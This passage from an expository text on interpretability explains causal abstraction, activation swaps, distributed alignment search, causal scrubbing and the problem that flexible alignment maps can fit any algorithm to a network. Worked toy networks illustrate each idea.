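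Geiger and colleagues find the idea of causal abstraction implicit in work that Herbert Simon and Albert Ando published in 1961. In 2015 and 2016, Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues developed methods for finding high-level causes in detailed data, and used them to identify El Niño from fine-grained climate measurements. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined when two causal models at different levels of detail are consistent. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern added a stricter definition in 2019, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. From 2020, Geiger and others applied these definitions to neural networks.

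### An algorithm and a network for the same task

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues use a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs have the same relation, which can be "same" or "different". The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs (A, A, B, B) or in neither (A, B, C, D), and no if they match in only one (A, B, C, C). Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task but pigeons have not, and some psychologists have argued that it requires a mind that manipulates symbols.

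The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. If every object is either 0 or 1, we can write it as a causal model with four inputs, A₁ to A₄:

B₁ ← 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ ← 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C ← 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

This is the high-level model, H. The low-level model, L, is a neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Let r(z) stand for z if z is positive and for 0 if it isn't. The network's functions are

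h₁ ← r(x₁ − x₂), h₂ ← r(x₂ − x₁), h₃ ← r(x₃ − x₄), h₄ ← r(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ ← r(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ ← r(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ ← r(h₁ + h₂), k₄ ← r(h₃ + h₄)

y ← r(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means the relations match, and a positive output means they differ. The sum h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair, h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference within the second, and k₁ + k₂ is the gap between those two sizes.

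The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, two unequal pairs of 0s and 1s would give an output of 1.98, which would wrongly indicate that the relations differ. The network would work for inputs of 0 and 1 without these two terms, but it needs them for other numbers. For example, the pairs (5, 0) and (3, 0) are both unequal, so the relations match, but their differences, 5 and 3, are 2 apart. Subtracting 0.99 times the sum of the differences, 8, brings the total below zero, so the output is correctly 0.

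### Intervening and translating in either order

To compare the network with the circuit, we need two translations. One, written τ (tau), turns a complete list of the network's values into a complete list of the circuit's values. The other, written ω (omega), turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the circuit. If i is an intervention on the network, let Run(L, i) be the values that all of the network's variables take under it. Then H is an exact transformation of L if

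τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the circuit. The definition requires both routes to end in the same place.

The translations may omit some of the network's states and interventions, but they must cover every state of the circuit and every intervention in the set under study. If one intervention on the network does everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their translations.

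This definition doesn't require a high-level variable to correspond to any particular part of the network. Constructive abstraction adds that requirement. The researcher assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, and the groups can't overlap. This assignment is written Π (capital pi). For each group, a function π (lowercase pi) maps the group's values to a value of the high-level variable. Together, Π and π form the alignment map, which determines τ and ω. If the result is an exact transformation, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

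For the circuit and the network, the alignment map is as follows.

| High-level variable | Group in the network (Π) | Translation (π) |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, one each | The same number |
| B₁ | h₁ and h₂ | 1 if they are equal, 0 if not |
| B₂ | h₃ and h₄ | 1 if they are equal, 0 if not |
| C | y | 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is positive |

The four units k₁ to k₄ belong to no group, so the circuit ignores them.

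For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), the second is (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which correctly indicates that the relations differ. If a researcher runs the network on the same input but replaces h₁ and h₂ with 1 and 0, their values for the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). The output is then r(−1.98) = 0, which indicates that the relations match.

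In the circuit, the matching intervention changes B₁ from 1 to 0. B₂ is already 0 because the last two inputs are 0 and 1. So C becomes 1, which also means that the relations match.

A single success proves little, but in this network we can check every case. With inputs of 0 and 1, each of the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ is 0 for an equal pair and 1 for an unequal one, and the rest of the network uses only these sums. Four cases therefore cover all inputs and all replacements of this kind:

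| h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Output | Network's answer | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Match | Match |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Differ | Differ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Differ | Differ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Match | Match |

The agreement depends on which interventions count. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1, but a researcher could set them that way. Because they are equal, the table's rule for B₁ would classify them as "same", but the network treats their sum of 2 as a difference. If the second pair is equal, the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "differ", while the circuit's output is "match". To keep the abstraction exact, we have to leave π undefined for that state. Geiger and colleagues accept this restriction because they mean constructive abstraction to concern states that the network can reach from real inputs. The circuit therefore explains the network's behavior only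 in those states.

### What the test takes from Pearl and Woodward

The two causal models and the interventions on them come from Pearl. Mediation analysis is a simple case of the same test. Geiger and colleagues show that asking whether a layer carries the whole effect of the input on the output amounts to testing a high-level model with three variables in a chain.

A circuit that passes the test also explains the network by Woodward's standard. A reader can use three short rules to work out what the network would have answered if it had represented the first pair as different. The reader would also know to alter h₁ and h₂ together to change the answer.

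The test also builds in part of Woodward's view about the right level of description. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment map breaks down into ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. In the example, the circuit ignores k₁ to k₄, merges h₁ with h₂, and treats the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the single value "different". They compare merging values with Yablo's pigeon, on which scarlet and crimson had the same effect. Under an exact transformation, values can be merged only if the difference between them doesn't affect the high-level outcome. This is Woodward's conditional irrelevance applied to every high-level variable at once.

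But the test does not determine which level of detail to use. Any network is an exact transformation of itself, and a model that maps inputs directly to correct answers, with no intermediate steps, passes for every network that answers correctly. Geiger and colleagues give an example from ordinary programming. Bubble sort orders a list by repeatedly passing along it and swapping neighbours that are the wrong way round. An exact description of the program can include every comparison, give only the state of the list after each pass, or state only that the program sorts its input. A researcher has to choose which description to test based on the purpose of the explanation.

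### Swapping activations between inputs

In a trained network, unlike the hand-built one, nobody knows beforehand which activations stand for "same" and which for "different", so nobody can write down the alignment map π. Researchers avoid this problem by using interchange interventions, which replace activations with the values they take on another input. The base is the input the network is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the replacement values.

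In an example from Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a researcher runs a language model on "The capital of Germany is", but replaces one component's activations with those it had for "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the component carries information that the model uses to choose the answer.

This is activation patching, though some researchers also use that name for other edits. On its own, it shows where some information is. Testing an algorithm also requires a prediction, which the high-level model provides. The researcher computes the high-level variable's value for the source, sets the variable to that value while running the high-level model on the base, and records the answer. The network should give the same answer. The source takes the place of π, because the researcher assumes that the activations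 it produces stand for the value it produces in the high-level model. If two sources produce identical activations but different high-level values, that assumption is inconsistent and the alignment has failed before any swap.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps on which the network and the high-level model give the same answer / all swaps tried

The example network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of a base and a source. With B₁ aligned to h₁ and h₂ together, all 256 swaps give the predicted answer (100% accuracy). If the researcher had wrongly aligned B₁ with h₁ alone, h₂ would keep its value from the base, and 176 swaps (69%) would give the predicted answer. The network itself answers every question correctly with either alignment, so only the swaps can reveal the mistake.

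The score compares only final answers, so it can be high even for a variable that the network doesn't compute. Suppose someone adds a variable E to the circuit that records whether the first and third objects are the same but has no effect on C. They align E with a unit that has no effect on the network's output. Every swap then leaves both answers unchanged, so the accuracy stays at 100% even if the network never compares those two objects. A researcher should therefore check that each variable in the high-level model affects the model's answer before treating a high score as evidence that the network computes that variable.

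### Rotating the activation space

Constructive abstraction requires the groups of units not to overlap, but trained networks often spread several pieces of information over the same units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that reports whether both of its inputs are 1:

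h₁ ← 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ ← 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output ← h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means yes. The network classifies all four possible inputs correctly, giving 0.08 for (1, 1) and a negative number for each of the others.

The candidate algorithm stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then checks whether both are 1. Suppose a researcher aligns V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. For the base (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Replacing h₁ with its value from the source (1, 1) changes it to 0.60. The network's output is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means no. The alignment fails because the same replacement in the algorithm makes V₁ and V₂ both 1, so its output is yes.

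The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°. If we plot h₁ against h₂, the network has in effect turned its two inputs by 20°, and turning the axes undoes this:

g₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

g₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Apart from rounding, g₁ equals the first input and g₂ equals the second. The researcher can now swap g₁ instead of h₁, changing its value from 0 to 1. Rotating the axes back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is 0.08, so the network's answer is yes, as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm described the network all along, but a test that assumed each unit stored a separate variable could not detect this.

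In a real network, nobody knows the angle in advance, and there may be hundreds of dimensions to rotate. Distributed alignment search finds a rotation by repeated adjustment. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many of the rotated dimensions each high-level variable gets. A program swaps values in the rotated space, rotates the result back, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the high-level model's. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, much as training adjusts weights, but the network's own weights stay fixed.

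The search is also fast. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 32. Geiger and colleagues needed roughly a second to test one choice, so testing them all would have taken about 19 years. Learning a rotation took just over eight minutes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to Alpaca, a language model, and lets the search learn how many dimensions each variable needs.

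Rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found "onion" representations, in which the direction of a pattern gives the symbol and its size gives the position in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored in a non-linear way in a pretrained large language model. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, so the absence of examples is weak evidence that none exist.

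### The experiment on same and different pairs

Geiger and colleagues tested the search on the task with two pairs. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples, representing each object by a random list of numbers. The trained network answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects that were not in the training data.

They compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether each pair is equal, as the circuit does. The second computes this only for the first pair and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores only the identity of the first object. For each model, they learned a rotation from 640,000 examples of swaps. They tried several layer sizes and numbers of dimensions and kept the best of three runs for each. The table gives the highest accuracy in each layer, and guessing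 would give 50%. The last two columns are for the first layer only. One shows the best result from a search over groups of neighbouring units, and the other shows the result from the unrotated alignment closest to the learned rotation.

| High-level model | Layer 1, % | Layer 2, % | Layer 3, % | Groups of units, % | Closest unrotated, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs compared | 100 | 67 | 53 | 60 | 73 |
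| First pair compared | 99 | 65 | 50 | 64 | 60 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 55 | 52 | 50 | 46 |

The network solved the task by comparing the two pairs, and it had done so by the end of its first layer. Without the rotation, a researcher might have concluded that it used some other method. The result for the identity of the first object also shows that the search doesn't succeed with every model that gives the right answers.

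A network could score well on "first pair compared" by storing both objects and comparing them later. To rule this out, Geiger and colleagues tried to identify the first object from the dimensions they had aligned with the comparison. Their accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing, so the network had reduced the pair to "same" or "different".

The same check had a different result for BERT. The researchers trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word implies the other reached 100% accuracy when aligned with dimensions in the ninth layer. But they could split those dimensions into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 97% to 98%. BERT had stored the pair of words in that layer, and later layers could still work out the relation from them. The perfect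 score showed that these dimensions determine the relation, but finding out what they contain took a further experiment.

The search itself may also produce misleadingly high scores. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which performed no better than chance. The search found nothing in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They conclude that the search cannot build new behaviour from random structure, but the rise in large networks suggests that a high score is weaker evidence when the search has more dimensions to choose from. If researchers put no limit on the alignment map, they can match any algorithm to any network.

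### Approximate abstraction

Few trained networks will match a simple algorithm perfectly. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which measures how nearly the two sides of the equation for exact transformation agree. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the two results, a probability for each intervention, and a way to combine the similarities into one number, such as their average. Interchange intervention accuracy is the version in which similarity is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't, and the similarities are averaged.

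These choices can decide whether an explanation looks good. The circuit describes the hand-built network perfectly when every input is 0 or 1. For other numbers, the network makes a mistake whenever both pairs are unequal but one difference is more than 199 times the other. Given 400, 0, 1 and 0, for example, it returns 2.01, which wrongly indicates that the relations differ. If we draw the four numbers at random between 0 and 1, this happens about 0.7% of the time, so the circuit is still very accurate on average. But it fails if we judge an approximation by its worst case, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed. The worst case is the better measure for someone guarding against attackers.

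We could make the circuit exact by adding a clause about differences more than 199 times as large. Geiger and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a network treats one particular unequal pair as equal, and ask whether the corrected algorithm is the better explanation. Under the simple algorithm, the network gave the wrong answer because it mistook the pair for an equal one, while under the corrected algorithm it made no mistake, since it did exactly what the algorithm specifies. They suggest that the simple algorithm may sometimes explain more, for instance if a larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects it, or if simpler algorithms generally predict better. Neither reason makes the simple algorithm more faithful, so a researcher who prefers it should still report the exception.

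### Trading coverage for accuracy

An accuracy of, say, 70% is hard to interpret because the algorithm might describe most of what the network does, or it might be wrong and succeed for other reasons. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by letting different algorithms describe different inputs.

Researchers trained GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes. They used distributed alignment search to test three hypotheses about what each layer stored: one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, each hypothesis was partly accurate. Among the sums of two numbers, the sum of the first two fit best, probably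 because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second.

A high-level model that stores only the total scored 100% at every layer. It is trivial because it includes no intermediate steps between the three numbers and their sum. Pîslar and colleagues use it as a fallback for inputs that no other model describes accurately. They define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs not assigned to the fallback. For example, a combined model might add the first two numbers first if the first number is 3 or less, add the last two first if it is between 4 and 6, and use the fallback otherwise. If the first two cases cover 60% of inputs, the strength is 60%.

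To build such a model, a program tests every pair of inputs as base and source, then assigns each algorithm as many inputs as possible while keeping accuracy above a chosen threshold. The numerical results are clearest for another task, in which GPT-2 Small had to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with only 64 possible inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required perfect accuracy, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they accepted 80% accuracy, every algorithm covered all the inputs on its own.

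A researcher studying that network can therefore choose between a simple algorithm that covers every input but fails on up to a fifth of the swaps, and a more complicated account that never fails but leaves some inputs unexplained. Which is better depends on whether a wrong explanation would do more harm than a missing one. The program groups inputs by which swaps succeed, so the complicated account's high accuracy within each group is partly a result of the sorting. Unless someone can say what the inputs in a group have in common, the account doesn't explain why the network adds in one order for some numbers and in another for others. The two tasks are also very simple and the model is small and old, so the results show that the method works in principle, but not much about how current language models calculate.

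### Where causal scrubbing disagrees

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also uses swaps to test a high-level model, but it can give a different result. It makes only those swaps that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. It never intervenes on the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues describe the procedure as replacing activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with those from random inputs, and replacing each relevant activation with one from a random input for which the high-level variable has the same value.

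As a result, causal scrubbing accepts some hypotheses that interchange interventions reject. Suppose someone claims that h₁ and h₂ store all four inputs, that h₃ and h₄ also store all four, and that the network reads the second pair of inputs from h₁ and h₂ and the first pair from h₃ and h₄. This claim has the pairs the wrong way round, but it still passes. Causal scrubbing may replace the values of h₁ and h₂ only with values from an input for which the hypothesized variable is the same. Since that variable supposedly contains the whole input, only the original input qualifies, so the replacement changes nothing and performance stays perfect.

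An interchange intervention exposes the mistake. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), and h₁ and h₂ are set to their values for the source (1, 0, 1, 0). According to the hypothesis, the network should compare the base's first pair, whose values are equal, with the source's second pair, whose values are not, and output "differ". Instead, it compares the source's first pair with the base's second pair. Both pairs have unequal values, so it outputs "match".

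In other cases, causal scrubbing is stricter. Suppose a researcher claims only that h₁ and h₂ store the comparison of the first pair, and doesn't say how the network handles the second. Interchange interventions let h₃ and h₄ work normally, so every swap succeeds. Causal scrubbing treats h₃ and h₄ as irrelevant and replaces their values with values from random inputs, so the network answers correctly only half the time. Since the claim about h₁ and h₂ is true, it is fair to reject it on this result only if the researcher meant to explain the whole behaviour.

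Causal scrubbing can also give two later units different versions of the same activation, each from a different input, which an ordinary interchange intervention never does. A hypothesis can therefore fail because of a combination of activations that no single swap would produce. Researchers who report that a hypothesis passed need to say which test they used, because causal scrubbing tests whether the network still works without everything the hypothesis leaves out, while interchange interventions check whether the parts it names have the effects it predicts.

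## Whether causal tests can single out one explanation

Even if a network responds to every activation swap as one algorithm predicts, a different algorithm might predict the same responses. Philosophers of mind faced this problem long before such experiments existed, when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation.

### Triviality arguments

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that a system carries out a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states in the same order. Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) later argued that this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a rock cools through four temperatures in four minutes, while a simple machine switches on, off, on and off. If the first and third temperatures stand for "on" and the other two for "off", the rock counts as running the machine's computation. With enough distinct states,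 the rock can match a run of any program in the same way. Saying that a brain computes something would then explain nothing, because a rock would compute it as well.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that matching one sequence of states isn't enough, because a computation also determines what would have happened from other states. The physical system must match that too. He also required the computation's states to have parts, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, with the parts affecting one another in the same pattern. Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction as a precise version of this idea, so one might expect it to rule out the rock and everything like it.

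### A map from any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the triviality problem returns if researchers may use any alignment map they like. Take any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions. Some alignment map then makes every interchange intervention turn out as the algorithm predicts. The conditions are:

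1. The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is big enough to hold the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and a spare unit in each layer.
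5. The network answers every input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind current language models, almost certainly meet the second condition when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact.

A tiny invented network shows how the proof works. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and reports whether both are 1:

u ← x₁, w ← x₂, output ← u + w − 1.5

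A positive output means yes. This network never compares its inputs, but a different algorithm that does compare them also always gives the right answer. It sets V to 1 if the inputs are equal and to 0 if they aren't, then answers yes if V and x₁ are both 1.

To match this algorithm to the network, we number the four possible inputs: (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4. The alignment map turns the activations for each input into two copies of its number, so the activations for (1, 0) become (3, 3). The first copy stands for V, with 1 and 4 meaning "equal" and 2 and 3 meaning "unequal". The second copy is spare. A swap replaces the base's first copy with the source's, which gives a mixed pair such as (1, 3). No input produces a mixed pair, so we can decide which activations the map turns it back into. We choose ones that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts:

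| Base | Source | Mixed pair | Algorithm's answer | Activations we choose | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | Yes | (2, 2) | 2.5, yes |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | No | (−1, −1) | −3.5, no |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | No | (−2, −2) | −5.5, no |

Once we fill in all 12 mixed pairs, every swap succeeds. No rotation of the two activations could reach this 100% accuracy. But the map works only because we computed the algorithm's answer for each pair and wrote it in. The map compares the inputs, and the network contributes only the ability to output yes or no.

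The general proof does this layer by layer. There are more real numbers than inputs, so a single number can identify the whole input. The third condition guarantees that suitable activations exist for every mixed state. The spare unit preserves information about the base that a swap would otherwise erase.

### Learning such maps in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

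They began with the task of judging whether two pairs have the same relation. With rotations, the comparisons were easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third, as Geiger's team had reported. With the flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network makes its comparisons disappeared. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible map scored over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

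The second task uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Anna". The algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task during training, yet models of all four sizes matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps when their weights were random. The largest model started to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start of training.

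These results seem to conflict with the fifth condition, since a model with random weights doesn't answer correctly. Geiger and colleagues are right to include that condition when they summarise the theorem. Without a swap, the map translates the activations and then reverses the translation, so the network's answer doesn't change. If that answer is wrong, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under any map. The appendix to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes the same point.

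The experiments score models on runs with swaps, and a flexible map can steer those runs to the right answer even though the same models fail when they run normally. Swap accuracy can therefore reach 100% in untrained models that don't implement the algorithm even on the loosest definition, so the score alone isn't sufficient evidence that a model implements it. Checking a model's ordinary accuracy would expose these cases, but it would not expose a wrong algorithm in a model that does the task well.

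On the task with two pairs, no map scored much above 50% for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. The trained network produced different activations for every input they tried, so the activations still contained the information. They conclude that the map was probably too small to memorise what the proof requires. Geiger and colleagues say more generally that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the necessary maps. That matches the results for this algorithm but not for the others, where the maps were nearly perfect.

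### Control without prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that contrived maps give real control. They write that, on a minimal interventionist view, such an implementation "looks impeccable". The map specifies a change to the network for every change to the algorithm, and the results always agree. The changes are also modular, so an engineer can alter one high-level variable without changing the others.

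They give an example with the circuit for the two-pair task, which compares the objects in each pair (B₁ and B₂) and then compares the results (C). Consider a second circuit:

D₁ ← 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

D₂ ← the final answer, worked out from all four objects in one step

C ← D₂

D₁ has no effect on the answer, and nothing in this circuit compares the second pair separately. But B₁ is the same as D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so each circuit's values can be computed from the other's. To carry out "set B₁ to 0" in this circuit, an engineer sets D₁ to 0 and gives D₂ a new function that returns 1 if A₃ and A₄ differ. This circuit then always gives the same answer as the first would with B₁ set to 0.

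Most people would deny that the second circuit uses the first one's method. Geiger and colleagues still call it an implementation, but one that may explain little. They doubt that anyone could ask for more than this kind of control when explaining only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time. Usually, though, researchers have seen a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do with other inputs or after more training. The task may also be open-ended. If a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces really uses the general algorithm, she should be able to compare pairs of arrows too.

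They cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and colleagues as evidence that causal analysis can help with this. In one task, a language model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. Variants of the task change an incidental detail, such as giving the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Locating the model's causal variables helped to predict its behaviour on variants where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it matched the new input to an algorithm it already used. Huang's team used only linear maps, so their result doesn't show that more flexible maps would predict worse.

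This reply concedes that Woodward's central requirement can't exclude contrived maps if they answer every what-if question about the algorithm correctly. Requiring invariance would count against a map that fails on new inputs, but not against the map in the theorem, which holds for every possible input. The trouble with that map is that nobody could extend it from the inputs they have studied to the ones they haven't, because each entry has to be worked out separately. This limits what people can do with the explanation, which pragmatists have always said matters.

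### Several explanations that all pass

Some ambiguity remains even without strange maps. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Sutter and colleagues summarise the results as showing that several algorithms could match one network, and that a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example with circuits. The input is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers commonly test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking that the output stays correct. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. No preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves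 the network unchanged.

In this case, a wider range of interventions singles out one circuit. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but a circuit with only B would predict 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such change.

More interventions don't always single out one explanation, as the first of the adding networks shows. Its three hidden units copy the inputs, and the output unit adds all three activations at once. One algorithm for the task adds the first two numbers and then the third, while another adds the last two and then the first. Suppose the base is 1, 3 and 5 and the source is 2, 6 and 1. If we take the first two units' activations from the source, the output is 2 + 6 + 5 = 13, as the first algorithm predicts. If we take the last two instead, the output is 1 + 6 + 1 = 8, as the second predicts. Every other swap also gives the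 predicted output, so both algorithms score 100%.

Both descriptions are true in the sense that matters for causal abstraction, because the network responds as each predicts. They conflict only if someone reads them as claims about the order in which the network adds, and it doesn't add in either order.

In the other adding network, unit A computes x₁ + x₂ and unit B copies x₃, so the hidden layer doesn't preserve the separate values of the first two numbers. The inputs 1, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 5 produce identical activations. If we replaced the sum of the last two numbers with 7, the second algorithm would predict 8 for the first input and 9 for the second, but any edit to the hidden layer would give the same output for both. So no map, however flexible, can match the second algorithm to that layer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network fails the second condition. Causal tests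 are most decisive where a network discards information, which transformers may do only approximately.

### Directions that mislead

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that can arise when researchers edit a direction in activation space instead of a single unit. The edit changes the model's behaviour as predicted, but through a parallel pathway rather than the feature the researchers meant to control.

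An invented network with one input makes the problem concrete:

D ← x, E ← 0, F ← x, output ← F + 2E

In normal operation, only F carries the input to the output. D copies the input but has no effect on the output, and E would affect the output but is always 0. The value along the direction halfway between D and E varies with the input because D does. If the base is 3 and the source is 7, replacing the base's value along this direction with the source's raises both D and E by 2. The output becomes 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, as we would expect if the direction carried the input to the output. The direction would score 100% on any pair of inputs, even though neither D nor E contributes to the output in normal operation.

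In a 2024 reply, according to Sutter and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the edits, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The second point is partly right, since the edit misleads only researchers who want to know how the network normally works. But those researchers can't tell from swap accuracy alone whether an edit is misleading.

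Liu and Chen found few misleading successes in unmodified models, although their check could miss some kinds. But a simple rotation produces the example, so it can't be dismissed as a product of overly flexible maps.

### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to track the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

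The paper applies the same idea to interpretability. If a method finds an explanation in a network with random weights, where training has produced no mechanism, then finding one in a trained network is weak evidence of a learned mechanism. The paper lists reports of such explanations in random networks from probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits, causal abstraction and methods that highlight the important parts of an input.

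As a remedy, it proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A trained network that beats all 20 random copies has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In the experiment with names, random networks also reached 100%. If all 20 copies did, p would be 21/21 = 1, and the trained network's perfect score would not distinguish it from the random copies.

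The paper tries this on probes, with 100 random copies each time. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The results were more encouraging for the latitude and longitude of places. In a small Pythia model, the initial representations of the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and probes on the trained model's last layers did significantly better than that.

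If a probe does no better on a trained layer than on a random network, training has not made the information easier for the probe to read. The layer may still contain the information, because random layers preserve much of what is in the words themselves. The choice of baseline therefore depends on the claim. Researchers can also make a baseline by randomising only one part of the network, rotating its activations, or using a copy from partway through training.

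*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test "a low bar". It can show that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both do. For that, the paper recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they measure error. Whether a single explanation is best then becomes a factual question. This is Pearl's question of identifiability applied to explanations. If several fit equally well, researchers should report the whole set. In the example with units A and B, they would report after the first test that either pathway is enough.

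This reveals the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. The paper takes the pragmatic view that a network has no single correct explanation independent of anyone's purpose. It also points out that a realist, who believes the network runs one particular algorithm, has just as much reason to ask whether the evidence could single it out.

### Restricting the map

A defender of causal tests could instead limit which alignment maps are allowed. This raises Franklin-Hall's variables problem in a new form, because the result again depends on what may count as a variable. Researchers have four main candidates for the limit.

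**Linear maps.** Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activations before it, so a network can easily use whatever lies along a straight direction. Sutter and colleagues also provide good evidence for linearity, although it isn't the main point of their paper. They gave small networks three pairs of objects and the task of answering yes if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm for this checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, then whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches, then whether either outer pair matches, and answers yes only if both checks succeed. They trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, so they knew the right explanation in advance.

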